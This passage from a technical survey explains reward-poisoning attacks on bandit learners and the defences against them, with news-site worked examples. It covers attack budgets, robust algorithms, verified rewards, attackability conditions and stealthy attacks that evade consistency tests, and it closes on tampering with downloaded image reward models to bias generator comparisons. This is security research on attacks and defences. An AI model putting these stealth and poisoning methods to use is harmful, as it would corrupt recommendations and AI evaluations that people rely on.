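These bounds assume that genuine rewards are not too erratic. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption and Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Tani and Futami, 2026) allows for noise with occasional values so extreme that its variance may be infinite. Its attacker also acts after seeing the pull. With finite variance, the attack term is dC as before. With heavier tails, it is multiplied by a power of T. If the noise has a finite moment of order 1.5 but no finite variance, the factor is T^(1/6), or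 10 for a million rounds. A budget of 1,000 with ten features then adds about 100,000 to the bound instead of 10,000. The attack term probably grows because the learner uses a threshold to limit the influence of surprising rewards, and this threshold has to rise over time to let genuine extremes through.

### The price of caution

SE-WR widens its intervals by C/N whether or not anyone attacks. Without an attack, the recorded averages of the best arm and an inferior arm differ by about Δ, and the learner drops the inferior arm when 2w(N) falls below Δ. If random noise were negligible, that would happen after 2C/Δ pulls of the inferior arm, which would add 2C to the regret. The same holds for each of the K − 1 inferior arms, so the wider intervals add regret of order KC even without an attack.

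Suppose a site with a million visitors has one good article and nine others with a gap of 0.2. The table shows what SE-WR loses without an attack, including the allowance for chance.

| Assumed budget | Showings before the learner drops an inferior article | Total loss in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,800 | 5,100 |
| 100 | 4,600 | 8,300 |
| 1,000 | 16,900 | 30,500 |
| 10,000 | Never within the horizon | 180,000 |

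With an assumed budget of 10,000, the learner would need to show each article about 118,000 times. For ten articles, that is about 1.18 million showings, but there are only a million visitors. The learner therefore shows all ten equally often throughout and loses as many clicks as it would by choosing at random. Exaggerating the threat can do nearly as much harm as a successful attack, which would reduce clicks by about 200,000.

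The value of a moderate allowance depends on how likely an attack is. If the site allows for an attack budget of 1,000 and nobody attacks, it loses an extra 25,000 clicks. If somebody attacks within that budget, SE-WR loses at most about 75,000 clicks, while a learner without the allowance may lose nearly 200,000. On these figures, the allowance reduces the expected loss if the chance of such an attack is more than about 17%. The threshold would be lower if a successful attack did lasting damage beyond the lost clicks.

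Lykouris and colleagues note this drawback of wider intervals and propose a remedy that works against medium attackers. Their learner runs a fast copy with no allowance for attacks and a slow copy that acts with probability 1/C. Without an attack, its regret is about twice that of ordinary successive elimination. The remedy doesn't work against strong attackers because it requires that the attacker not know when the slow copy will act.

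PE-WR also has a weaker guarantee when there is no attack, with regret of order √(KT), whereas an ordinary learner has logarithmic regret at any fixed gap.

### What the experiments tested

Wang and colleagues simulated ten arms with mean rewards from 0.9 down to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. Each trial lasted 200,000 rounds, and they ran ten trials for each learner with attack budgets of 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000. The attacker chose an inferior target arm at random and used Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB until its budget ran out.

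Wang and colleagues report that, among learners given the attacker's budget, SE-WR and its variants had sublinear regret, while the earlier methods did poorly, including Lykouris and colleagues' pair of fast and slow copies. Among learners not given the budget, Lykouris and colleagues' learner with many copies did well without an attack, did poorly at a budget of 6,000 and failed at 9,000. In this group, only the learners that choose among SE-WR variants still had sublinear regret at 9,000. A second set of simulations, with larger gaps between the best arm and the rest, gave similar results.

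All of these simulations use the same attack strategy, designed against UCB, so the results don't establish the worst case. An attacker who knew that the learner was SE-WR could, for example, use the whole budget to hide the best arm, as in the proof of the lower bound. Wang and colleagues suggest that their learners could do even better under more sophisticated attacks, but they did not test any.

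The simulations also don't confirm the bounds, because the budgets are too large for the bounds to be informative. A learner that always pulled the worst arm would lose 0.45 × 200,000, or 90,000. With a known budget of 9,000, KC is 90,000 before any constants. With an unknown budget, KC² is 90 million even for a budget of 3,000, and the bound for choosing among copies is about 590,000.

The result for SE-WR at the larger budgets is hard to reconcile with its published rule. While all ten arms are candidates, each can have at most 20,000 pulls in 200,000 rounds. With a budget of 9,000, C/N is then at least 0.45, so the learner would drop an arm only if its recorded average was more than 0.9 below the highest. No arm would fall that far below, because the largest true gap is 0.45 and the attack lowers other arms only moderately below the target. With a budget of 6,000, the required difference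 is more than 0.6, which no arm would reach either. Under the published rule, SE-WR would therefore pull all ten arms equally often to the end and lose about 45,000, as would a learner that chose arms at random. The simulated learner may have used narrower intervals than the rule prescribes.

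## When no learner can resist, and what a defender must add

The learners in the previous section withstand a strong attacker only if they know its budget or the budget is small. Wang and colleagues give a general theorem, adapted from Zuo and from earlier work on linear bandits. If a learner has regret R without an attack, some strong attacker can make the learner's regret linear at an attack cost of order R. As in the oracle attack, the learner's guarantee limits how often it pulls arms that the attacker has made look worse than the target, and only those pulls add to the attack cost.

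R must hold for every problem of the same kind, because the attacker turns the true problem into a different one. For example, a site that always shows article A is immune to attack and has no regret as long as A is the best article, but its regret is linear on any problem where B is better. So for every learner, either its regret is linear on some problem even without an attack, or some attacker with a sublinear budget can make its regret linear.

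### Faster learning makes attacks cheaper

Ma and Zhou work this out for adversarial bandits, using losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. Suppose the learner's regret grows like T^α, where α is 1/2 for Exp3. The attacker leaves the target arm's losses alone and raises every other arm's loss to 1. If the target's loss is always at least ρ below 1, the oracle argument applies with ρ as the margin, so the number of pulls of other arms and the total change to the losses are both at most about T^α/ρ. The attacker can therefore steer a faster learner, one with a smaller α, with less total change to the losses.

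Ma and Zhou simulated this attack on Exp3 with two arms, whose losses were always 0 and 0.5. The attacker targeted the arm with a loss of 0.5. Exp3 pulled it in 81.5% of 1,000 rounds and 98.5% of a million, while the average change per round fell from 0.19 to 0.01. The table compares their results for a million rounds with those for the same attack on UCB, calculated as in the earlier examples with σ = 1/2.

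| | UCB (calculated) | Exp3 (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls of the worse arm without an attack | 124 | 14,500 |
| Regret without an attack | 62 | 7,250 |
| Pulls of the better arm under attack | 124 | 15,000 |
| Attack cost | 124 | 14,500 |

The attack cost is more than a hundred times as high for Exp3 as for UCB, but a site using Exp3 also loses more than a hundred times as much to exploration when nobody attacks. For both algorithms, the attack cost is about twice the learner's regret without an attack.

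The theorem gives a total change that is enough for the attacker, but sometimes far less is needed. UCB has logarithmic regret, yet an attacker who can enter any value needs a total change that grows only like √(log T). Ma and Zhou prove a lower bound for attackers who don't know which algorithm they face. If such an attack works on every learner with regret of order T^α, then on some problem and some learner it needs a total change of at least order T^α. Their proof uses a version of Exp3 tuned to have regret of that order.

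The attacker must change the losses more in total when the target arm's loss is 1, the maximum, in every round. Raising the other arms' losses to 1 then only produces a tie, so the attacker also has to lower the target's loss slightly each time the learner pulls it. A larger reduction makes the learner settle on the target sooner, but adds more to the total change in nearly every round. Ma and Zhou let the reduction shrink over time and find that the best balance gives a total change of order T^((1+α)/2), which is T^(3/4) for Exp3. In their simulation of this case, Exp3 pulled the target in 92.4% of a million rounds, with a total change of 114,000.

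They also attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 by Yang and colleagues that accounts for an attacker with a stated budget. The target again had a loss of 0.5, and the horizon was a million rounds.

| Budget ExpRb allows for | Rounds in which it pulled the target | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 |
| 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 |
| 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 |

The attacker exceeded the budget every time, so these results don't contradict ExpRb's guarantee. They do show that the attack needs more corruption and is less successful when the allowance is larger. But a larger allowance also weakens the guarantee when nobody attacks, because ExpRb's regret bound grows in proportion to the allowance.

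### Why the bound grows with C²

The same theorem explains why PE-WR, which isn't given the attacker's budget C, has a regret bound with a C² term. Suppose a learner that isn't given C guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β for every C.

1. Without an attack, C is 0 and the regret is of order T^α.
2. By the theorem, an attacker with a budget of order T^α can then force regret of order T.
3. At that budget, the guarantee is T^α + T^(αβ). It can hold only if this sum is at least of order T. Since α is less than 1, αβ must be at least 1.

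So β must be at least 1/α, and for α = 1/2 the attack term is at least C². Wang and colleagues prove this bound on β for every α from 1/2 up to 1. The table shows the best guarantees the argument permits over a million rounds, omitting constants.

| α | Smallest β | No attack | C = 100 | C = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1,000 | 11,000 | No limit |
| 2/3 | 3/2 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 174,000 |
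| 3/4 | 4/3 | 31,600 | 32,100 | 74,900 |

PE-WR attains the top row, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of arms. The argument doesn't show that any learner attains the other rows.

For bounds of the form T^α × C^β, the same steps show that β must be at least 1/α − 1. The bound for choosing among copies of SE-WR, which grows like √C × T^(2/3), meets this limit exactly. A learner that doesn't know C can't have a bound of the form log T + C^β for any β, because an attack of total size about log T would break it.

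SE-WR does better because it is given the budget. When it allows for a budget of C, its regret is of order KC even if nobody attacks. The theorem then guarantees success only for an attacker who uses that much corruption, which is more than C. The theorem also doesn't cover medium attackers, because their budget is charged for changes to arms that the learner doesn't pull. This is why learners can achieve regret of log T + C against them without being given C.

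The theorem means that a defender can stop looking for a setting that blocks every small attack. Changing the exploration rate or the confidence intervals only trades more loss in ordinary times for more resistance under attack. To do better, a site has to remove one of the proof's two assumptions, which are that the attacker can alter the reward of every pull it dislikes and that the learner has no other source of information. The site can restrict the alterations or obtain some rewards that the attacker can't touch.

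### Verified rewards

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that can spend resources in any round to see the genuine reward, for example through a secure channel or an audit. The attacker is strong and can alter every reward that the learner doesn't verify.

Their simplest defence, Secure-ETC, explores first and then commits to one arm:

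1. Pull the arms and verify every reward until the learner can name the best arm with a probability of error of at most 1/T.
2. Pull that arm in all remaining rounds and ignore the rewards.

An attacker can't affect the first stage, because every reward is genuine, or the second, because the learner no longer uses rewards. Expected regret is of order log T divided by the gap, summed over the inferior arms, as it would be without an attack. The expected number of verifications is of order log T divided by the gap squared, also summed over the inferior arms.

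The news site, with a gap of 0.20, could explore with the elimination rule from the previous section, without the allowance for an attack. It would then need about 2,800 verified showings of each article, or 5,700 in all, and would lose about 570 clicks by showing B. With ten million visitors instead of one million, the number of verifications would rise only to about 6,600.

Committing permanently to one article is risky for a news site, since article A may go stale without the site noticing. Secure-ETC also takes a long time to choose between nearly equal arms, and Rangi and colleagues acknowledge that it may still be exploring when the horizon ends. Their alternative, Secure-UCB, mixes exploration with exploitation throughout. Its regret and expected number of verifications are of the same order as Secure-ETC's.

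No learner can restore logarithmic regret with substantially fewer verifications. Telling two arms apart with an error probability of about 1/T takes on the order of log T genuine rewards, and the attacker can make every unverified reward uninformative. Rangi and colleagues prove that if the number of verifications grows more slowly than log T by even a small power of log T, some attack raises the regret above any fixed power of log T once the horizon is long enough. This is weaker than proving linear regret, so a site with slightly too few verifications may still have sublinear regret.

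These results hold for fixed gaps, and the numbers grow quickly as the gap shrinks. With a gap of 0.01, the site would need more than a million verified showings of each article, so it would verify every visitor's response. If it can afford only B verifications, it has about B/K genuine rewards per arm, which can't reliably reveal a gap much smaller than √(K/B). An attacker with an unlimited budget can hide such a gap for the whole horizon. Rangi and colleagues prove that, for any learner, there is a problem on which regret is at least of order

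T × √(K/B).

For two articles and a million visitors, this regret is about 14,000 clicks with 10,000 verifications and 141,000 with 100. Without an attack, an ordinary learner has regret of order √(KT), or about 1,400. Any sublinear cap on verifications therefore cannot restore the ordinary guarantee across all gaps, although regret can still be sublinear if the cap grows with T. If each verification counts as one lost click, regret and verifications together total at least order T^(2/3), or about 10,000.

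When the attacker's budget is also limited, Rangi and colleagues combine verification with BARBAR, the learner from Gupta and colleagues that never drops an arm permanently. Their version, Secure-BARBAR, verifies the first B/K pulls of each arm. It then uses the average of those rewards as a check: if an arm's later average differs from the verified one by more than a set margin, the learner replaces it with the nearest value inside the margin. However much the attacker spends, it can't move an estimate any further. Leaving out logarithms and the number of arms, the part of the regret that comes from the attack is at most of order

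min(C, T/√B).

With a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, the limit T/√B is 10,000. An attacker with a budget of 100,000 can then cause a loss of order 10,000 instead of 100,000. Verification does not change the bound for attackers with budgets below 10,000. Halving the limit requires four times as many verifications.

Secure-BARBAR's bound covers only medium attackers, which Rangi and colleagues call weak. For strong attackers, they say that a similar modification of another learner gives the same bound multiplied by log T, provided the learner knows C. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) applies the idea of two budgets to several learners that share their verifications. Before deciding whether to alter a reward, its attacker sees which arm a learner has chosen and whether the learner will verify the reward, so it need not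 spend any of its budget on verified rounds.

The protection depends on what the site checks. Signing click records or reading clicks from a trusted server wouldn't stop fake visitors. To stop them, the site would have to verify that each visitor was a real reader, which is likely to cost more.

### Settling for most of the reward

Zuo's defence needs neither verification nor knowledge of the budget, but it gives up on sublinear regret. It aims for a competitive ratio, which compares the learner's total reward with that of always pulling the best arm, both counted in true mean rewards. For any fixed ε above 0, Zuo gives learners that with high probability earn at least

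(1 − ε) × (reward of the best arm) − o(T)

against any strong attacker with a sublinear budget, provided that genuine and altered rewards lie between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, the learner keeps at least 90% of the best possible reward, less an amount whose share of the rounds tends to zero.

The simpler of Zuo's two learners, called a smoothed response, is epsilon-greedy with a fixed exploration rate ε. Because the learner keeps trying every arm at a steady rate, the attacker has to keep using its budget to make the best arm look bad, and a sublinear budget eventually runs out.

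Suppose an attacker with a budget of 1,000 erases clicks on article A, and the site uses ε = 0.1. While B has the better recorded average, the site shows A to 5% of visitors. After N showings, the attacker can have lowered A's average by at most 1,000/N, which is less than the gap of 0.20 once N exceeds 5,000. A reaches 5,000 showings after 100,000 visitors, and the site loses about 19,000 clicks in that time. From then on, A has the better recorded average, and the site loses another 9,000 clicks to exploration. It therefore keeps about 272,000 of a possible 300,000 clicks, or 91%.

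With a budget of 10,000, the attacker could suppress A for all one million visitors, and the site would get little more than a third of the possible clicks. The theorem still holds because it applies when the budget is a small enough share of a long horizon. But the o(T) term can allow a very large loss at any particular horizon.

Zuo's other learner, the quantal response, has the same guarantee. It explores an arm less often the further that arm's observed average falls below the best one. Both learners were simulated with two arms over 100,000 rounds, against an attacker who erased up to 1,000 of the better arm's successes. More exploration helped them find the better arm sooner but reduced their reward in the long run.

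A better learner of this kind can't remove the loss altogether. Zuo shows that for every learner, some attack with a sublinear budget keeps the ratio below 1 by a constant amount. The designer can make ε small, but the learner then explores less and takes longer to recover from an attack.

### Problems that resist attack by their structure

In a linear bandit, the learner uses features that the arms share, so the attacker can no longer lower one arm's rewards without affecting what the learner believes about the others. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) show in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that, for some target arms, no strong attacker can then succeed with a sublinear budget.

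Their example has three arms with two features each. Suppose the arms are articles D, E and F, the features are slant and length, and the reward is the minutes a visitor spends reading. Each article's expected reward is a weighted sum of its slant and length, and both true weights are 1. The learner is given the features but not the weights.

| Article | Slant | Length | True minutes (weights 1 and 1) | Altered weights −2 and 1 | Altered weights −0.4 and 0.3 |
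|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| F | −1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The attacker wants the site to show D in nearly every round. With a sublinear budget, it can't alter most of D's rewards, so the learner correctly learns that D is worth 1 minute and the weight on length is 1. The attacker can still distort the learner's estimate of the weight on slant. If only D and E existed, a false weight of −2 on slant would lower E's estimated value to 0 and make D look best. But the same weight raises F's to 4. Whatever the weight on slant, the estimated values of E and F add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more, and D can't look best.

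LinUCB, a standard linear version of UCB with no special defences, can therefore resist this attack, but only because it uses the features. UCB would treat the three articles separately, so an attacker could lower E and F as usual. Wang, Xu and Wang call a problem attackable for a given target if every learner with sublinear regret is vulnerable, so one such learner that resists is enough to make the problem unattackable.

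More generally, whether the attack can succeed depends on whether there are false weights, no larger than the model allows, that leave the target's expected reward unchanged and put every other arm's below it by a positive margin. If such weights exist, the attacker can generate every non-target reward from them, and any learner with sublinear regret will settle on the target. If none exist, LinUCB withstands every attack with a sublinear cost. Convex quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the largest possible margin. In ordinary bandits, the special case where every arm has its own feature, the attacker can always find suitable weights.

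Resisting attacks that promote one target doesn't necessarily protect the site's reward. In the example, the attacker could promote F instead. The weights in the last column leave F at its true value of 1 minute and make D and E look worse. F is no better than D, so the site would lose 2 minutes per visitor, the same loss as if the attacker had promoted D.

The attacker doesn't need to know the true weights. Wang, Xu and Wang give an attack that first makes the target look best for a limited time to learn its true reward, then checks whether suitable false weights exist. On attackable problems, the total change it makes to the rewards is of order T^(3/4) against LinUCB and T^(4/5) against a learner designed to resist corruption, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations with 30 arms and 10,000 rounds, it succeeded against both. They redrew each problem until it was attackable, so the simulations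 don't measure how common resistant problems are.

Combinatorial bandits need a stricter definition of "attackable". Each choice is a set of basic options, such as the road segments that make up a route, and the learner sees results for the individual options. With 20 segments there are about a million possible sets. An attack that treats each set as a separate arm may have to alter a number of results that is sublinear in T but exceeds any realistic horizon. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts a problem as attackable only if the number of altered results is both sublinear in T and at most polynomial in the number of basic options.

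By this standard, secrecy can protect a learner. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a problem that an attacker can attack if they know it in advance, but not if they must learn about it during play. In ordinary bandits, by contrast, not knowing the mean rewards hardly raises the attack cost. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that attacks on combinatorial bandits may be extremely difficult in practice. One specially constructed problem is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it does rule out an attack that works on every attackable problem without prior knowledge. They also prove that an attacker without prior knowledge can succeed in several practical applications, including ranking search results and finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points.

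*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear result to problems in which each action also affects the learner's next situation. It covers linear Markov decision processes, where both the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another are linear in known features. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state.

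As in the linear bandit, the attacker looks for false reward weights that leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged. In every state the target policy reaches, the weights must also make the target action better than every alternative by a positive margin, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that an attack with sublinear cost exists if and only if such weights exist. When there is only one step, the condition is the same as Wang, Xu and Wang's.

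They tested the condition on three simulated control tasks: making a two-legged robot run, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pendulum. Because these tasks aren't linear, they trained a model to produce an approximate linear description of each one. For each task, they collected 100 descriptions that the condition classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. An attack counted as successful if the learner adopted the target policy. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

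Separate training runs on the same task could produce descriptions with opposite classifications, so the classification applies to the learned description rather than the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that it may guarantee nothing about the original environment. About one attack in ten also succeeded in cases classed as robust, a risk that a defender relying on the classification would have to accept.

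## Attackers who see less, change less or must avoid detection

Most of the attackers described so far see every pull, can set rewards to any value and never have to avoid detection. Real attackers usually lack at least one of these powers. Several papers study attackers who lack one, so we can estimate how much each power helps.

### Attacking without seeing the pulls

Xu and colleagues designed an attack that corrupts only an initial stretch of rounds and never checks which arm the learner pulled. It has three phases:

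1. The attacker sets the rewards of all arms to 0.
2. The attacker sets the target arm's rewards to 1 and all other rewards to 0.
3. The attacker stops, and the learner receives genuine rewards until the horizon.

Damaging the target arm in phase 1 makes all arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps pulling all of them and collects many zeros from the best arm. If the attacker suppresses only the better arms, the learner abandons them early, after collecting few false records from them. The attacker may then have to intervene again each time the learner returns to them.

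Xu and colleagues simulated two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds, with the worse arm as the target. Against UCB, phase 1 lasted 34 rounds and phase 2 lasted 66. Their version of UCB uses a bonus of √(log T / N), and a short calculation shows why so few rounds are enough.

- After phase 1, each arm has 17 pulls and an average of 0. The better arm's index is √(10.8 / 17), or 0.798.
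- In phase 2, the learner pulls only the target, whose average rises to 66/83, or 0.795.
- In phase 3, genuine rewards keep the target's average near 0.8. With its bonus, the target's index stays above 0.798, so the learner has no reason to pull the better arm again.

The attacker corrupted 0.2% of the rounds. The same phase lengths worked against Thompson sampling, while against epsilon-greedy each phase took 150 rounds. In general, the attacker must corrupt on the order of K log T / µ² rounds against UCB or Thompson sampling, where µ is the target's mean reward, and on the order of Tε/µ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, against epsilon-greedy with a fixed exploration rate ε.

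Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result for learners that rely only on each arm's average reward and number of pulls. If such a learner has sublinear regret without an attack, then on some problem an attacker can make its regret linear by corrupting a sublinear number of rounds. The corrupted averages and counts look like those of an uncorrupted problem in which the target is the best arm, so a learner that does well on that problem must choose the target here too. This result is weaker than those for the three standard learners because it guarantees linear regret on some problem, not control over the learner's choices on every problem.

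Xu and colleagues note that Exp3, which doesn't rely on plain averages, withstands this attack. Corrupting a few rounds can add only a little to its true regret. Ma and Zhou's attack on Exp3 succeeds because their attacker alters rewards for as long as Exp3 keeps pulling other arms.

### What this attacker must still know

To choose the length of each phase, the attacker needs to know the horizon, the algorithm and the target's mean reward. On the news site, where UCB has a bonus of 1.5√(log t / N), the attacker wants A's bonus to stay below B's true mean of 0.10 for a million visitors. This takes about 3,100 zeros for A, so phase 1 lasts about 6,200 visitors. Another 345 recorded clicks then raise B's average to 0.10. The attack corrupts about 6,600 rounds, or 0.7% of the total, and about 1,550 of the values the learner receives are false.

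Suppose instead that the attacker believes B's mean is 0.20. It stops after only 780 zeros for each article. B's average falls towards 0.10 as genuine responses come in, and within about 10,000 visitors the site shows A again. Each time the site shows A, A's index now rises on average, so A recovers and the attack fails.

Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker who has to estimate the target's mean during phase 1 needs a number of corrupted rounds of the same order. Their rule for ending the estimation uses the number of times the learner has pulled the target, which an attacker who never observes pulls can't count. But that attacker can predict the number closely, because the arms all look alike to the learner in phase 1 and it pulls each in about 1/K of the rounds.

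The attack must corrupt many more rounds when the target's mean is close to the lowest possible reward. *Beyond Reward Suppression* points out that the number of corrupted rounds is no longer sublinear once the mean falls to order √(K log T / T). On the news site, the attack can't promote an article that fewer than about 0.8% of visitors click, because phase 1 alone would need more than the million visitors.

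### Whether a medium attacker needs a budget of order T

Xu and colleagues' attacker is at most a medium attacker, yet it succeeds by corrupting few rounds. Wang and colleagues write that in the corruption model an attacker must corrupt the best arm's reward in all T rounds to match what a strong attacker can do with a total change of order log T. Both results are correct, but they concern different attacks and learners.

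Wang and colleagues describe what they call a naive attack, in which the attacker has to keep lowering the best arm's reward until the horizon. Xu and colleagues' attacker can stop early because the zeros it has already inserted keep the learner away from the best arm.

Wang and colleagues also say more generally that linear regret requires a corruption budget C of order T. This is true for learners built to resist medium attackers, because these learners' regret is at most a power of log T plus a term of order C. UCB and Thompson sampling are exceptions, since an attacker can mislead them by corrupting on the order of log T rounds. A site therefore gets this protection only if it uses a learner designed to resist corruption.

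### Rewards that must be valid

Xu and colleagues' attacker enters only values between 0 and 1. The attacks on UCB that need the smallest total change use values outside that range. Jun and colleagues and Zuo showed that an attacker who can enter any value needs a total change of order √(log T). Rangi and colleagues prove that if every recorded reward must lie between 0 and 1, the total has to be of order log T.

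Their proof starts from a property of UCB. In their version, an arm with N pulls has the index

average + √(8 log t / N).

The average can't be below 0, so the index is above 1 whenever N is less than 8 log t. A competing arm's average can't be above 1, so its index exceeds 1 by at most its bonus, which is small after many pulls. The learner therefore always returns to a neglected arm, however low its rewards have been. Rangi and colleagues prove a conservative version of this result. Once t is large enough, UCB has pulled every arm at least log(t/2) times, whatever the sequence of rewards, even if an attacker chose it. This bound applies after about 13,000 rounds with two arms and 650,000 with ten. At a million rounds, it guarantees about 13 pulls of each arm.

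An attacker with budget C can shift the average of an arm with N pulls by at most C/N. If C grows more slowly than log T and every arm has at least log(t/2) pulls, this shift tends to zero and the learner eventually ranks the arms correctly. Rangi and colleagues' theorem covers budgets that are smaller than log T by a factor of at least a small power of log T. For two arms and a budget of √(log T), it gives regret of order √T from about 170 million rounds onward, and weaker bounds before that.

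The attacks that change rewards least in total overcome the exploration bonus with one very negative false reward. When rewards are clicks, the attacker can't enter a value below zero, so it has to wait for the bonus to shrink, which takes on the order of log T pulls.

Rangi and colleagues also describe an attack that achieves this order. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker changes the reward to 0. The attacker doesn't need to know the means or the algorithm, only that the learner has logarithmic regret and that the target's mean is above zero. Against UCB, the total change is of order (K − 1) log T / µ², where µ is again the target's mean.

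On the news site, this attacker erases every click on A. The site shows A about 3,100 times, so the attacker erases about 930 clicks. If it could enter any value, a total change of about 6 would be enough. Rejecting invalid values therefore forces the attacker to make about 150 times as much change, but the site still loses nearly 200,000 clicks. Xu and colleagues' attacker, which can't see the pulls, needs about 1,550 false values for the same result, roughly two-thirds more than the 930 needed here.

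### Attackers who can't touch the best arm

A restaurant can offer its own customers discounts in return for good ratings, but it usually can't change a rival's ratings. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies bandits in which each arm belongs to a seller who wants it pulled as often as possible. Each seller can change only its own arm's rewards, by up to a fixed total.

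They prove that UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling all have regret of order max(B, K log T), where B is the sum of the budgets of all sellers except the owner of the best arm. The bound holds for any strategy the sellers use. It also covers a single attacker who controls every arm but the best one. For UCB, the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm with gap Δ and budget Bᵢ is at most

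max(3Bᵢ / Δ, 81σ² log T / Δ²) + 3.

If B's publisher can add 1,000 clicks to its own article, the site shows B to at most about 15,000 of a million visitors and loses at most about 3,000 clicks. An attacker who erases 930 clicks on A gets B shown to nearly everyone. False clicks for B lose their effect as the site shows B more often and collects genuine responses. Erasing clicks on A has a lasting effect because the site stops showing A and never collects the responses that would correct A's record.

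Feng and colleagues also show that a seller facing UCB does best by spending its whole budget the first time the learner pulls its arm, whatever the other sellers do. Even then, the regret is of order max(B, K log T), so the bound is tight.

This restriction protects a standard learner more than any of the others, with no change to the algorithm. The protection ends as soon as a seller can also damage a rival's record, for instance by posting bad reviews of the best restaurant.

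### Tests of whether an arm's rewards are consistent

If mean rewards are fixed, an arm's average should settle over time. An attack that keeps lowering the average leaves a visible trend. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, turn this into a test that a site can add to any learner.

After each round, the learner puts an interval around each arm's recorded average, with half-width β(N), the same confidence margin that Jun and colleagues' attacker uses. It raises an alarm if the intervals calculated so far for any arm have no point in common. Without an attack, all the intervals contain their arms' true means with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

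Article X from the earlier example has a mean of 0.9. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, its interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.95 after 100 genuine showings. An attacker who then drags the average down towards 0.4 sets off the alarm when it reaches about 0.8, well before X looks worse than the target, Z, at 0.5.

An attacker who starts in the first round can shift an arm's average further without raising an alarm, because β(1) is large. Suppose the first arm the learner pulls isn't the target and has a recorded reward of r. To avoid an alarm, that arm's average must never fall below r − β(1) − β(N). As N grows, β(N) tends to zero, so the lowest safe average approaches r − β(1). If this limit is above the target's mean, the arm still looks better than the target and the attack fails. Wang, Wang and Wang prove this for UCB and epsilon-greedy. So, over a long enough horizon, the test catches any reliably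 successful attack with a probability at least close to the chance that r exceeds the target's mean by more than β(1).

With three articles, β(1) is about 0.33, so r has to exceed 0.83. This happens about three times in four if the site shows X first, and about once in a hundred if it first shows Y, which has a mean of 0.6. The site's protection thus depends on which article it shows first and how much of it one visitor reads.

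The simulations used 10 or 30 arms with normally distributed rewards and a noise level of 0.1. The test detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB with high probability, and the number of arms and the horizon made almost no difference. These conditions favour detection because the arms' means came from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the gaps between them were typically about ten times the noise.

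When r is below the threshold, an attack can succeed and be no more likely to raise an alarm than unaltered data. Broadly, the attacker has to falsify each arm's rewards consistently from the start instead of forcing them down later. Wang, Wang and Wang give such an attack with a total change of order log T. Against UCB, the total change grows as the inverse square of the distance between r and the threshold, and against epsilon-greedy it can grow as the inverse fourth power. In their simulations, the stealthy attack ran to the horizon, while the alarm stopped Jun and colleagues' attack early.

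The dependence on r arises because, until the learner has pulled the target, an attacker who doesn't know the means can't tell how far to lower the first reward. The oracle attacker knows the means and subtracts a constant amount from each arm's rewards, which the test can't detect. Knowing the means therefore helps an attacker much more when somebody checks the records than when nobody does.

The test is also weak for clicks, because single clicks are noisy. With two articles and σ = 1/2, β(1) is about 1.56, and no click can exceed the target's mean by that much. The test protects articles with a long genuine record much better than new ones. An attacker who erases every click on A from the first visitor onward leaves a run of zeros, which the test accepts as consistent. But if the attacker arrives after A has had 10,000 genuine showings, the test raises an alarm once A's average falls from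 0.30 to about 0.24.

Wang, Wang and Wang also construct a learner with logarithmic regret that a stealthy attack almost always defeats, so low regret alone doesn't guarantee that the test will work. They don't settle what a learner should do after an alarm, though they mention restarting its estimates as one option.

### Altering the reward model before the learner starts

Some attackers have no access while the learner is running. Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, study bandits that compare AI image generators using stored images. Each arm is a generator, and pulling it means taking the next image from that generator's log. The reward is the image's score from a neural network called a reward model. Many people download such models from Hugging Face, a public repository.

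The attacker can read the logs but can't change them. It makes small changes to the reward model's weights once, before the learner starts. The size of the attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights.

Because the attacker knows which image comes next, it can calculate UCB's whole run in advance. Each forced pull can be written as inequalities between the arms' indices. If the reward model is linear, these inequalities are linear in the changes to the weights, and a standard solver finds the smallest change that satisfies them all. Forcing every pull takes (T − K)(K − 1) inequalities, or 194 for three arms and 100 rounds. Hosseini and colleagues prove that a solution almost surely exists if the model has more weights than inequalities and the images vary enough. In an idealised case, the required change shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of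 the number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. A version with fewer inequalities adds one only when the best arm is about to be pulled, which in practice happens about log T times.

They tested the attack on two public reward models, one that scores how attractive an image is and another that scores how well it matches its prompt. The arms were five image generators, each producing 100 images for each of 30 prompts. The attack success rate was between 90% and 100% for about 80% of prompts. In a separate test, the success rate was about 25% with no change to the weights, and increasing the size of random changes barely affected it.

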